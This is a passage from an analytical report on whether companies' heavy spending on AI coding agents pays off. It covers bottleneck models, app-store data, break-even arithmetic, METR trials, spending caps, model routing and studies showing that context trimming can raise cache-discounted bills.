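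G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is how strongly a stage depends on what it receives from the previous one, and σ is how easily more of that material can replace human work. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. A σ below 1 means that the two are complements, so a pile of extra code is worth little without more people to deal with it.

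Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that this would lead to 54% more files changed, close to the measured 51%. Applying the formula at each later stage gives 9.1% more releases, compared with the measured 10.2%. Even if autocomplete had produced an infinite amount of code, the formula would give only 9.5% more releases. In this model, a tool that only writes code had nearly reached its limit for increasing releases by 2022, and agents increase them further because they also help with later stages.

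The close fit is less impressive because the researchers chose two numbers to match five results. The model also keeps human effort at each later stage fixed. In practice, a developer who saves a day on writing code can spend it on review, and the company in He and colleagues' study found 50% more reviewers.

Part of the pattern may also have causes other than bottlenecks. Agents tend to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the line count, though this can't explain why pull requests rose so much more than releases. Counting releases also ignores their size, so a team that still publishes once a month but puts twice as much into each version would show no gain. Some of the work may not have been ready for release after 30 weeks, since the increase in releases built up gradually.

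Data from CircleCI, which runs companies' automated builds and tests, suggest that a few teams avoid the bottleneck. Average activity rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's summary, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. At the median team, activity on unfinished features rose by 15%.

### New apps and their users

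Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people used the additional software. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. After years of decline, new apps on Google Play rose from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month. New releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

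Total use didn't grow with the number of apps. The total downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months stayed roughly flat on Google Play, as did total ratings on Apple's store. For Chrome, total downloads fell, as they had been doing before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

This may mean that many of the new apps are poor. AI makes it easy to publish an app, but testing and improving it until people want it still takes human work. Demirer and colleagues say that their data fit a second explanation equally well. People have limited attention, and search rankings and recommendations show them only so many apps, so even good new ones may just compete with each other for the same users.

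They also conclude that the new apps did not help people find ones that suit them better, which seems too strong. If 21% of 40,000 monthly apps used to reach ten ratings and 14% of 100,000 do now, the number rose from 8,400 to 14,000. The months behind these figures don't match exactly, but the number of apps with at least a small audience may well have grown even as the share fell.

App store counts also reflect little of the work at Uber or Salesforce, whose engineers mostly improve existing products and internal systems. A faster payment system or a repaired billing tool adds no new app, and the GitHub data cover only public code. The increase in finished software is therefore still unmeasured at most companies with large token bills.

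## Whether the spending earns its cost

At most companies, AI costs so little per employee that a tiny rise in productivity would pay for it, but the heaviest users need a rise of about 50%. It is hard to say whether companies get these gains, because few measure what AI brings in, and surveys of executives can't detect gains as small as the typical firm needs.

### The break-even rule

Using AI is worthwhile if

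V > T + w·h

BCG's *The AI Bill Lands on the CEO's Desk* (2026) defines the "return on intelligence" as the value of what the AI adds, divided by the combined cost of the tokens and the time people spend directing the AI and checking its work. The consultancy sells advice on AI spending, but the calculation is ordinary accounting.

People's time can easily cost more than the tokens. Suppose an agent repairs a bug for $3 in tokens, and an engineer who costs $125 an hour spends 10 minutes describing the bug and 20 minutes checking the repair. The total is $65.50, and tokens make up less than 5% of it. The agent saves money only if the engineer would have needed more than about 31 minutes to fix the bug alone.

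Over a whole year the calculation is simpler, because an engineer's total output already reflects the hours spent on prompting and checking. If the engineer's work is worth what the engineer costs, the gain needed is the token bill divided by that cost. At Uber's cap of $1,500 a month, an engineer who costs $250,000 a year can use $18,000 of tokens and then has to produce 7.2% more. Jensen Huang's $250,000 of tokens for a $500,000 engineer requires 50% more. The other employee costs in this table are assumptions:

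| | Tokens per month | Employee's annual cost | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp's median firm, October | $16 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| A large company advised by Bain | $200 | $250,000 | 1% |
| Uber's cap | $1,500 | $250,000 | 7.2% |
| Ramp's top 1% of firms, October | $10,200 | $250,000 | 49% |
| Huang's ratio | $20,833 | $500,000 | 50% |

The second row comes from Jue Wang, a partner at Bain, in an Associated Press article republished by Carrier Management (2026). Wang multiplied $200 a month per developer by 20,000 developers to show how a company arrives at a bill, here $4 million a month, that no general manager had planned for. A 1% gain would cover it. The growth is more worrying than the amount, since clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month, according to Wang. At that rate, $200 would become $1,600 in six months, and the gain needed would rise to nearly 8%.

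These percentages depend on the assumptions. In the JetBrains survey, handling suspected AI-generated material from colleagues took an average of 1.6 hours a week. If one engineer's AI use takes up that much of colleagues' time, it adds about $10,000 a year in costs, and the gain needed at Uber's cap rises from 7.2% to 11.2%. Extra work may also be worth less than usual, since a company presumably does its most important projects first. But if an engineer who costs $250,000 produces work worth $500,000, a 3.6% gain would cover the cost of the tokens.

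Falling prices also reduce the gain needed to cover the cost. Fortune (2026) cites Ramp's finding that the price businesses pay per million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68. Tokens that cost $18,000 at the March price cost about $10,600 in September, so the gain needed drops from 7.2% to 4.3%.

### How a good average hides a poor last dollar

A company can earn more than it spends on AI overall and still lose money on much of the spending. According to Larridin, the first third of spending on AI coding tools brings 85% of the productivity gains. Suppose an engineer uses $60,000 of tokens a year and the gains are worth $100,000. The average return is $1.67 per dollar, but by Larridin's split, the first $20,000 brings in $85,000 and the other $40,000 brings in only $15,000, or about 38 cents per dollar. Cutting the budget to $20,000 would raise the company's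 net gain from $40,000 to $65,000.

Larridin sells dashboards that show customers this pattern, and the 85% comes from its own data. The JetBrains study, which has no such interest, allows a separate estimate of where a company should stop. If the elasticity of output on spend is e, one more dollar of tokens brings in

e × (value of output) / (token spend)

The last dollar spent on tokens breaks even when it adds one dollar of output, so the best token spend is the elasticity, e, times the value of the engineer's output. With the JetBrains elasticity of 0.13 and output worth $250,000 a year, the best spend is $32,500 a year, or about $2,700 a month. The elasticity's 95% interval gives a range of about $600 to $6,700 a month.

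Uber's cap is well within this range, but Huang's ratio is above it. Justifying his ratio would take an elasticity of 0.5, and the top of the JetBrains interval is 0.32. The median developer in Jellyfish's data used about $52 of tokens a month, far below even the lowest estimate. If the formula is roughly right, most developers should be using more AI, and the complaints about waste apply only to a small group of the heaviest users.

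The formula assumes that the tokens caused the extra commits and that an extra commit is worth as much as any other. Both assumptions probably overstate AI's value. If the extra commits are worth only half as much, the best amount to spend falls to about $1,350 a month, slightly below Uber's cap.

### What buyers and sellers say

Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, has expressed the most quoted doubts of any buyer. In a podcast interview in May, he said that the link between Claude Code use and better products "is not there yet". Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that Macdonald found it very hard to tell whether Uber was producing "25% more useful consumer features". Uber buys these tools rather than selling them, so he had less reason than most to exaggerate in either direction.

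But Uber needs far less than 25%. It has about 5,000 engineers, according to the British engineering body IET. If all of them used the full $1,500 a month that Uber later allowed, the bill would be $90 million a year, the cost of 360 engineers at $250,000 each. A 7.2% gain in useful features would pay for that, and an executive could easily fail to notice it. Macdonald's remark is therefore good evidence against a dramatic improvement but weak evidence that the spending lost money. He also said that Uber would have to start trading token costs against headcount, which is the right comparison because Uber could hire 360 more engineers with the same money.

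Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was more positive. He told investors in May that autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code and that AI was "creating employees with superpowers". Neither remark measures the value of the results, and chief executives have good reason to sound confident on earnings calls. In August the technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using frontier tools while its cost per token fell. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing than earlier in the year. A lower cost per token helps, but it doesn't resolve Macdonald's question about features.

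Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, was much harsher. He told CNBC in July that something had gone "completely wrong" and that American businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value. He also accused AI labs of having "completely, irresponsibly, oversold" their models, according to Lichtenberg. Palantir sells software that helps companies use AI, so it benefits if customers decide that buying tokens directly from the labs is a mistake. Karp must hear plenty of customer complaints, but in these remarks he named no company and gave no figures.

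Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in a July blog post that companies using models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "paying twice", once for the tokens and again by handing over the proprietary knowledge that makes the models useful (Nolan, 2026). Under the break-even rule, handing over that knowledge is a third cost, though companies aren't billed for it. It could be large for an investment firm whose methods are its main asset, and close to zero for a company that uses agents to fix ordinary bugs. It also depends on whether the provider learns from customers' data.

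Nadella was promoting Microsoft's approach to the problem, and The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* points out that Microsoft helped create that problem. He doesn't oppose heavy AI use. In an interview covered by Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly*, he called himself a tokenmaxxer and said tokenmaxxing was addictive.

Some companies, such as the research firm SemiAnalysis, see gains and keep paying. SemiAnalysis's spending on Claude reached a rate of $10.95 million a year. Its analyst Doug O'Laughlin told Thompson (2026), in *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era*, that agents clearly had value, but that companies that "just go crazy" were clearly wasting money. He thought nobody yet knew the right ratio of AI costs to labour costs.

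The clearest example outside coding is a retailer that installed an AI recommendation engine in a few pilot stores. In *CFOs are hitting a ‘cost wall’ on AI* (Estrada, 2026), Lan Guan, Accenture's chief AI and data officer, says the retailer's sales rose but it also got an unplanned cloud bill of millions of dollars a month. Estrada doesn't report how much sales rose, and the bill should be compared with the profit on the extra sales, not the sales themselves. A shop that keeps 5 cents of each dollar of sales would need $40 million more in sales to cover a $2 million bill.

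None of these companies supported its verdict with an audited gain. An auditor can check a token bill against invoices, but the gain depends on what the company would have earned without AI, which has to be estimated.

### Why the gain is hard to find in the accounts

JetBrains employees reported saving a median of 10 hours a week with agents, but JetBrains pays them the same salaries either way. The company gains only if they use the time for something valuable or if it can manage with fewer people. Employees also choose what to hand over to AI. *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) cites an executive quoted by Axios who said they tend to automate what they dislike rather than what creates value.

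The costs are easier to see, but companies often misclassify them. BCG divides token spending into three categories. Tokens that build something reusable, such as a redesigned workflow, are an investment. Tokens that employees use for everyday work are an operating expense. Tokens used inside a product, such as a customer service agent, are part of the cost of each sale. If a company puts all three into one IT budget, it can't tell whether its bill is rising because staff are wasting tokens or because customers are buying more.

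Elisity, a cybersecurity company, tries to get around these problems with a measure it calls "bionic head count". As The Star explains, it divides AI spending by the average cost of an employee to get a number of virtual employees, adds them to the human ones, and divides revenue by the total:

revenue per head = revenue / (employees + AI spending / average cost of an employee)

Suppose a company has revenue of $60 million and 200 employees who cost $150,000 each, so revenue per head is $300,000. If it spends $1.5 million on AI, that counts as ten virtual employees, and revenue has to grow by 5%, or $3 million, to keep revenue per head the same. This compares the AI spending with hiring ten more people, which is a sensible test. But revenue also depends on prices, competitors and the economy, and each can easily move it by more than 5% in a year. Elisity's result also depends on its contract,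 which charges a flat rate for 150 users. Its marketing chief said that spending would quadruple if the company paid by the token.

Looking at many companies together doesn't solve the problem. Rogelberg reports that profit margins at the seven largest technology companies rose from 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins in the rest of the S&P 500 grew by only 10%, and sees little sign of widespread returns on AI outside technology. The comparison ends around when many of the large token bills began. Even a good return on the median firm's AI spending would be far too small to detect among everything else that affects margins.

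### Surveys of firms

The largest survey of results, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their own firms over the previous three years. It found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment and 89% reported none on labour productivity, according to People Matters. The central banks of Britain and Germany and the Atlanta Fed helped run the survey, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. They sell neither AI nor advice about it, which makes this better evidence than most.

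Still, the finding is weak evidence about tokenmaxxing. The researchers revised the paper in March 2026, so it covers years when most companies had chatbots rather than agents. The typical firm also spends so little that a gain of 0.2% would pay for its tokens. An executive whose firm had gained 0.2% would reasonably report no effect.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. For an employee who costs $100,000, that gain is worth $1,400 a year, about seven times the median firm's AI spending per employee in Ramp's October data. For an engineer who reaches Uber's cap, the gain would cover less than a fifth of the token cost. If the forecast is right, light use easily pays for itself, but heavy use does so only at firms that gain much more than average.

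A smaller American survey is more encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 corporate executives about AI's effects and found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. More than half of the firms had invested in AI. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a modest average gain can come from a minority of firms while most see none.

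Consultancies report more disappointment, but they usually hold AI to a harder standard than whether it earned back its cost. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) cites Bain's survey of 951 large companies, in which savings from AI fell well below projections, though most of the companies planned to spend more. A company that spent $1 million on tokens and saved $4 million would have made a good investment, but it would count as a disappointment if it had expected to save $10 million. Savings also exclude revenue from anything new that AI allowed the company to sell.

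In Accenture's survey, 23% of top executives reported "widespread and sustained" business value from AI across their organization. A firm where AI had transformed only customer support might not meet that standard. A separate Accenture survey of British firms found that 90% had yet to integrate AI successfully, and many said the gains went mostly to individual workers rather than the whole company. Bain and Accenture both sell help to companies that want more value from AI, so they stand to gain from these findings.

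UBS's best-known figure is its June estimate that the cost of tokens was "a real concern for ~60% of organizations". Its analysts later wrote that the figure "now feels higher". Lichtenberg doesn't give the sample or the question. The figure is only about cost, so it can't show that returns are poor. Companies also worry about rent and wages, which they keep paying because they get something for the money.

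In a July report, Vincent Gusdorf, head of AI analytics at the credit rating agency Moody's Ratings, recommended a more disciplined approach to AI. He told the Associated Press, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI." This is a good explanation of how returns could be poor, though not a measurement of them. When an agent can build an internal dashboard in ten minutes, nobody asks whether anyone will use it, as somebody would if it took a week to build. The company then pays for the tokens and for the time people spend looking at the dashboard.

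Some studies measure time instead. *By every measure, U.S. companies are winning on AI adoption* (Bove, 2026) cites March research from the Brookings Institution that found AI saved 2.3% of all working hours in the United States. Since 43% of workers used AI at work, the average user saved about 5% of their hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. If users put a tenth of that time to good use, its value would cover the median firm's AI spending. But such figures usually come from workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong.

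### What METR's trials found

The best-known evidence of such errors is METR's trial of early-2025 tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer.

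A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80. They had defined the tasks before a random draw decided which ones allowed AI, so they couldn't make AI look better by choosing easier tasks for it or splitting them up. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

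The slowdown METR found does not apply to all developers. In an earlier trial, 96 Google engineers finished a complex assigned task about 21% faster with AI (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). The METR developers knew their own code extremely well, so AI had less to contribute. Only 44% of them had previously used Cursor, the main tool in the trial. The programmer and blogger Willison suggested that people need much more practice than they expect before AI makes them faster.

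The tools have since improved, and the slowdown may have ended. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others refused to take part at all, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made task times hard to measure.

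If tasks like these fill half of an engineer's week, an 18% saving frees 9% of their time, more than the 7.2% needed to cover spending at Uber's cap. A 4% saving frees 2%, which would cover about $400 of tokens a month. Both savings figures are probably too low now, because the agents available in late 2026 are much better than those in the trial, but no later trial has replaced them.

Workers' own estimates are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even 1.4 times would add $100,000 of value a year for an engineer who costs $250,000.

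An error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would account for all of the lower estimate. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. They could see public work from two of them and were confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so AI enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

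Speed gains exceed value gains partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, as many JetBrains employees did. If an agent takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand but is worth only two hours of work, the real gain is one hour, not 19. Epoch AI makes the same point about code that would not have been worth writing without AI.

This problem also affects estimates that don't depend on memory. METR (2026) used a language model to judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff. The results implied that AI had made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower.

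### Returns that come late

Poor returns in the first year don't prove that the spending was a mistake, because earlier technologies also took a long time to pay off. The best-known case, which the economist Paul David described in 1990, is the electrification of factories. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts, so they gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work.

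A software company that gives engineers agents but keeps the same review process is fairly similar to a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the belts. This fits the finding that code grew far more than releases did. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned in July that productivity gains from AI were still years away. Peter DeSantis of Amazon compared the shock over AI bills to the early days of cloud computing, when successful customers suddenly noticed how much they were spending. Amazon sells cloud computing and has a large stake in Anthropic, so it has an interest in customers being patient.

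This argument can excuse any amount of spending, and many technologies that disappointed at first went on disappointing. A factory that bought a motor too early still had the motor, whereas tokens are gone once the model has processed them. The things a company built with them and the skills its employees learned can last, so a better test is whether either would still be useful if the spending stopped. Employees who prompted an agent for throwaway prototypes to climb a leaderboard probably learned something from the first few but very little from later ones.

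A company can also wait for token prices to fall. Suppose it could have spent $1 million on tokens in March to redesign a process and gain $300,000 a year. Waiting until September would have saved about $410,000 on the same tokens and lost $150,000 of gains, so waiting would have been better. But if the project had cost $900,000 in staff time and $100,000 in tokens, waiting would have saved only about $41,000, so starting in March would have been better.

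The case for starting early is therefore strongest where people's time is the main cost, because falling token prices don't make it cheaper to train staff or reorganize their work. Wang told The New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that the industry doesn't talk enough about the shortage of people who can help companies get value from AI. Bain has an interest in this claim because it sells the services of such people, but the shortage would help explain why companies have found it much harder to get more value from tokens than to buy more of them.

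## How companies limit and redirect token spending

Companies can lower an AI bill by capping what employees spend, moving work to cheaper models, or sending the models less text. A cap is the surest method, but it cuts useful work along with the waste. Cheaper models can save a lot if they rarely fail. Deleting old context usually makes the bill larger at current prices, although it looks like the most painless way to save. Some companies are also changing how they judge employees' use of AI.

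### Caps, alerts and cut-offs

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were all limiting their employees' use of AI by June 2026. AT&T had restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and Meta was reportedly limiting its spending on Anthropic and other tools. The best-known limit is Uber's, at $1,500 per employee a month.

A monthly cap mostly affects people who use agents heavily every day. Shopify's automatic cut-off, which stops a sudden spike in someone's spending, is better suited to catching a runaway agent because it can act long before the monthly total looks unusual. An alert leaves the decision to a person. Salesforce's old monthly ceilings were much like alerts, since an engineer could exceed them by pressing a button.

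In the *TraceLab* records of 4,265 coding sessions, the average session cost $9.70. At that average, a $1,500 monthly limit would pay for about 155 sessions, or seven per working day. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost at least $178 each, so they made up at least 18% of all costs. A company that paused each session when its cost reached $178 and asked the developer whether to continue would interrupt only one session in a hundred.

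A cap on each employee's spending may not catch a failure like Amazon's $1.8 million attempt to match author details with products. The charges belonged to a project, so Amazon needed an alert tied to the project's budget.

The main drawback of caps is that they also cut useful work. To save much, a cap has to limit the heaviest users, and in the JetBrains study only about 36% of their tokens were unconnected with commits. If a cap cut their tokens at random, about 64 cents of every dollar saved would come from use connected with commits. Employees would presumably give up their least useful sessions first, so the real loss may be smaller. But someone who reaches the limit on the 20th of the month has to stop even useful work.

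The study's estimate that output rises by 0.13% for each 1% increase in tokens allows a rough calculation of what Uber's cap would save and lose. Suppose an engineer's output is worth $250,000 a year before the cap:

| Monthly spending before the cap | Tokens saved per year | Output lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $6,000 | $9,200 |
| $3,000 | $18,000 | $21,500 |
| $6,000 | $54,000 | $41,200 |
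| $12,000 | $126,000 | $59,200 |

On these figures, the cap saves money only on engineers who had been spending more than about $4,000 a month. The result is very uncertain, because the cap saves money in every row at the low end of the study's interval but loses money in every row except the last at the high end.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the engineers they studied chose how much to spend, so the estimate does not measure the effect of an imposed budget. Uber has reported a lower cost per token, but that figure doesn't show how its cap affected engineers' output. A company could measure the effect of a cap by imposing one on a random half of its teams for three months and comparing the finished work of the two halves.

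Caps on token use work better over longer periods. At JetBrains, engineers' rankings by weekly token use had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.6 from one week to another, while rankings by five-week totals were much more consistent. A weekly cap would therefore often stop people who were just having a busy week. Caps also have to change when new models arrive. One new frontier model accounted for 45% of all JetBrains tokens within two weeks of its arrival, and engineers used more tokens per commit with it, so an unchanged cap would have allowed less work.

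Limits can waste time too. When JetBrains employees described how they had lost time, 24% of the substantive answers were about practical obstacles such as setup, credentials, outages and quota limits. The study doesn't give a separate figure for quotas.

Agarwal and colleagues advise companies to try cheaper models, caching and better context management before capping engineers' token spending, because these methods lower the price of each call and let engineers use agents as before. Trying cheaper models before caps seems sensible, but the evidence on context management is much less encouraging.

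### Sending work to cheaper models

Model routing means sending each task, or part of a task, to the cheapest model that does it well enough. A company can make a cheaper model the default and let people ask for a better one. It can also use software that estimates how hard each request is, or start every task on a cheap model and move it to a frontier model if the output fails tests.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent tasks a month on a frontier model at $2 each, for a total of $2,000. If it moves 600 of them to a model that costs $0.40 per task, the bill falls to $1,040, a saving of 48%.

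If the cheap model fails on 20% of the 600 tasks, and the frontier model would have done them correctly, rerunning those 120 tasks on the frontier model adds $240, and the saving is still 36%. But if an engineer who costs $125 an hour needs five minutes to notice each failure, that adds another $1,250, and the total of $2,530 is higher than the original bill.

Routing a task therefore saves money only if

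f < (C − c) / (C + h)

Here f is the share of tasks on which the cheap model fails but the frontier model would succeed, C and c are the costs of a task on the frontier and cheap models, and h is the cost of human time lost to each failure. In the example, the limit on f is about 13%. If tests detect every failure automatically, h is close to zero and the limit rises to 80%. Routing is therefore much safer for a bug fix with good tests than for a market report that a person has to read.

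The difference in failure rates can be well under 13% on easy tasks. Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Code without added tools on 103 short coding tasks, and the small model Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 99% for the larger Sonnet 5. Both rates are too close to 100% to tell how much the two models would differ on difficult work.

Choosing which tasks to give a cheaper model is hard, because neither experts' difficulty ratings nor agents' own estimates predict token use well. This is a reason to try the cheaper model first and switch to a more expensive one if the result fails a test.

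Changing models mid-session also loses the cache discount on the conversation so far. In the earlier example of a bug repair on Sonnet 4.6, the context after 25 steps is 68,000 tokens. Rereading it on Sonnet costs about $0.02, while processing it for the first time on a model at a third of the price costs about $0.09. If the cheaper model does the rest of the work, the switch pays for itself by the fourth call. A router that switches models at every step could easily lose money.

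Open-weight models are another cheap option. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so a company can run it on its own machines or choose among hosting firms. Many of the best known, including DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, come from Chinese developers. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 9,400 agent runs, partly because the team could host it themselves. This avoided per-token charges but required a cluster of powerful chips. A company that buys such chips also pays for them when they are idle.

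A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task, because some models, such as Kimi-K2, use far more tokens than others on the same problem. If a model costs a fifth as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the company saves 40%, not 80%. Companies should therefore compare models by their cost per correctly completed task.

### Why trimming context can raise the bill

Most of an agent's cost comes from resending the same text, so removing some of that text seems an obvious way to save money. Tools can shorten a command's output before it reaches the model, delete old results later, or replace part of the conversation with a summary.

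Weinberger and Hozez tested three such tools with Claude Code and compared the provider's actual charges. RTK shortens command output by fixed rules. RTK-ML, an experimental version, also ranks search results by how relevant they seem. Headroom rewrites messages as they pass between Claude Code and the provider.

| Tool | Change in the bill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RTK | −2.7% | −5.6% to −0.1% |
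| RTK-ML | +6.8% | +2.8% to +11.3% |
| Headroom | +48.4% | +42.3% to +55.0% |

RTK-ML removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output but still increased costs. Tool output made up only about 3.3% of the total cost, so the cut could save only about 1.3%. The agent also took about 5% more turns with RTK-ML. None of the three tools measurably changed how often the agent succeeded.

These runs were short, averaging between four and five turns. In a session of 50 steps, more tool output would pile up, so there would be more to save. The standing instructions and tool descriptions would also be a smaller share of the cost than the 75% they reached here.

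Shortening text can also cause mistakes. In one case, RTK-ML replaced search results with a ranked summary, and the next command counted the summary's lines instead of the original results. The agent got a wrong number and no error message. In a separate test, an agent had to quote existing code exactly before changing it. Compression cut the cost by 59%, but usable edits fell from 27 out of 40 to 15.

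Deleting old results later causes a different problem. Everything after the deletion no longer matches the stored text, so it loses the cache discount once. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when the deletion is still worthwhile:

R·c·B > (1 − c)·S

R is the number of requests left in the run, B is the number of tokens deleted, S is the number of tokens after them, and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the ordinary input price. The left side is what the agent saves by not rereading the deleted text, and the right side is the extra cost of processing the later text again.

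In their example, an agent deletes a 1,000-token result that is followed by 5,000 more tokens, and cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary price. Each later request saves the equivalent of 100 ordinary tokens, but the deletion costs the equivalent of 4,500, so the agent needs 45 more requests to break even. Anthropic also charges 25% extra to store text in the cache, which raises the number to 58. The average GitHub Copilot session in Liu and colleagues' data had 41 calls in total, so a deletion like this would usually lose money.

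Yang and colleagues tested the idea in more than 20,000 runs of open models on software tasks. One common method hides all but the latest ten tool results. It cut costs by 19% and 25% with the two main models when there was no cache discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached tokens were a tenth of the ordinary price. From the eleventh command on, this method changes an earlier part of the conversation at every turn, so the agent keeps losing the discount.

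Waiting until the rule is satisfied and then hiding the old results in one batch was much better, but it still cost 2% to 3% more than leaving the context alone. With one of the two models, batching would have saved money if the agent had taken the same steps as before, but the agents worked longer because of the missing information. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and harness the researchers examined was cheaper than leaving the context alone across the whole range of current prices.

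Some methods did save money at particular prices. With cached tokens at a tenth of the ordinary price, batching saved 13% with GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs were long. Replacing old text with a summary saved 19% with Qwen3.8, but the share of problems it solved fell by 7.8 percentage points.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model and two agents, one of which Yang and colleagues also used. They deleted between 25% and 100% of the agents' reasoning, tool results, or both, except in the latest two turns. If every input token had cost the same, 26 of the 42 tests would have been cheaper than normal runs. With the cache discount, none was cheaper and 26 were significantly more expensive. Their calculation leaves out the extra charge for storing text, so the real costs would have been higher.

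The agents in that study often reread files after earlier tool results were deleted. The share of file reads that repeated earlier ones rose to as much as 7.5 times the normal level. Even so, 37 of the 42 tests showed no significant fall in the number of tasks solved. Deleting results immediately, before the model had read them, was much more harmful and significantly reduced success in 19 of 42 tests.

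Both studies calculated costs from token counts and price ratios instead of real bills, and both tested only software benchmarks. But they used different models, and the reason for the extra cost applies to any provider with a large cache discount. A company that pays the same price for every input token could still save money this way.

Giving an agent extra text to reduce its searching can be expensive too. Yang and colleagues gave agents up to about 14,000 tokens of code that seemed relevant to the task. The agents ran 18% to 34% fewer commands to read and search files, but their runs cost 33% to 42% more, and they didn't solve a measurably larger share of problems. An agent working without the added code would never have opened 80% of it.

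A smaller package of about 1,200 tokens, with only the three most likely functions, changed the cost by −12% to +5%. This fits Smékal's finding that a good description with concrete examples makes a run cheaper. A few precise lines can save the agent several steps. Adding thousands of lines of possibly useful code mostly gives it more to reread.

The safest way to save is to keep text out of the context from the start, as Writer's new harness did, because that leaves the cache intact. Customers can't easily rewrite the instructions inside a product they buy, but they can compare harnesses before choosing one.

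Employees can also start a new session for each new task. The 50-step run in the earlier example costs $1.74 with caching. Two separate 25-step runs cost a total of $1.43, which is 18% less, because the model doesn't have to reprocess the first run's text during the second. The saving disappears if the second run needs nine extra steps to find information that was in the first, so splitting a single difficult repair in two may not help. Separate sessions should help when someone has been using one long conversation for several unrelated jobs.

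### What Amazon tells managers to look at

Amazon changed its guidance for software engineers on October 27. Terkowitz (2026), a vice president and distinguished engineer, presented the change as a shift in focus from tools to outcomes in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Terkowitz called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity and wrote that "tokenmaxxing is at odds with frugality".

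The memo also allows engineers to decline to use current AI tools if their work doesn't benefit from them. They should document why and tell their manager, and Terkowitz calls this "a finding, not a failing". This could help the employees who felt watched when Amazon had its leaderboard, if their managers accept such findings.

But Amazon still measures AI use. Terkowitz wrote that the old measures still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He encouraged managers to compare the people near the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use, asking the light users what is holding them back and checking whether the heavy users' output is rising accordingly.

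This is a reasonable way to start a conversation, but managers could easily expect too much from heavy users. At JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. Judging by the study's comparison between engineers, a difference that large goes with only about 60% more commits. A manager who expects output to rise in proportion would conclude that almost every heavy user is wasteful. Comparing engineers also gives light users a reason to run a few needless prompts, though a much weaker one than a public ranking did.

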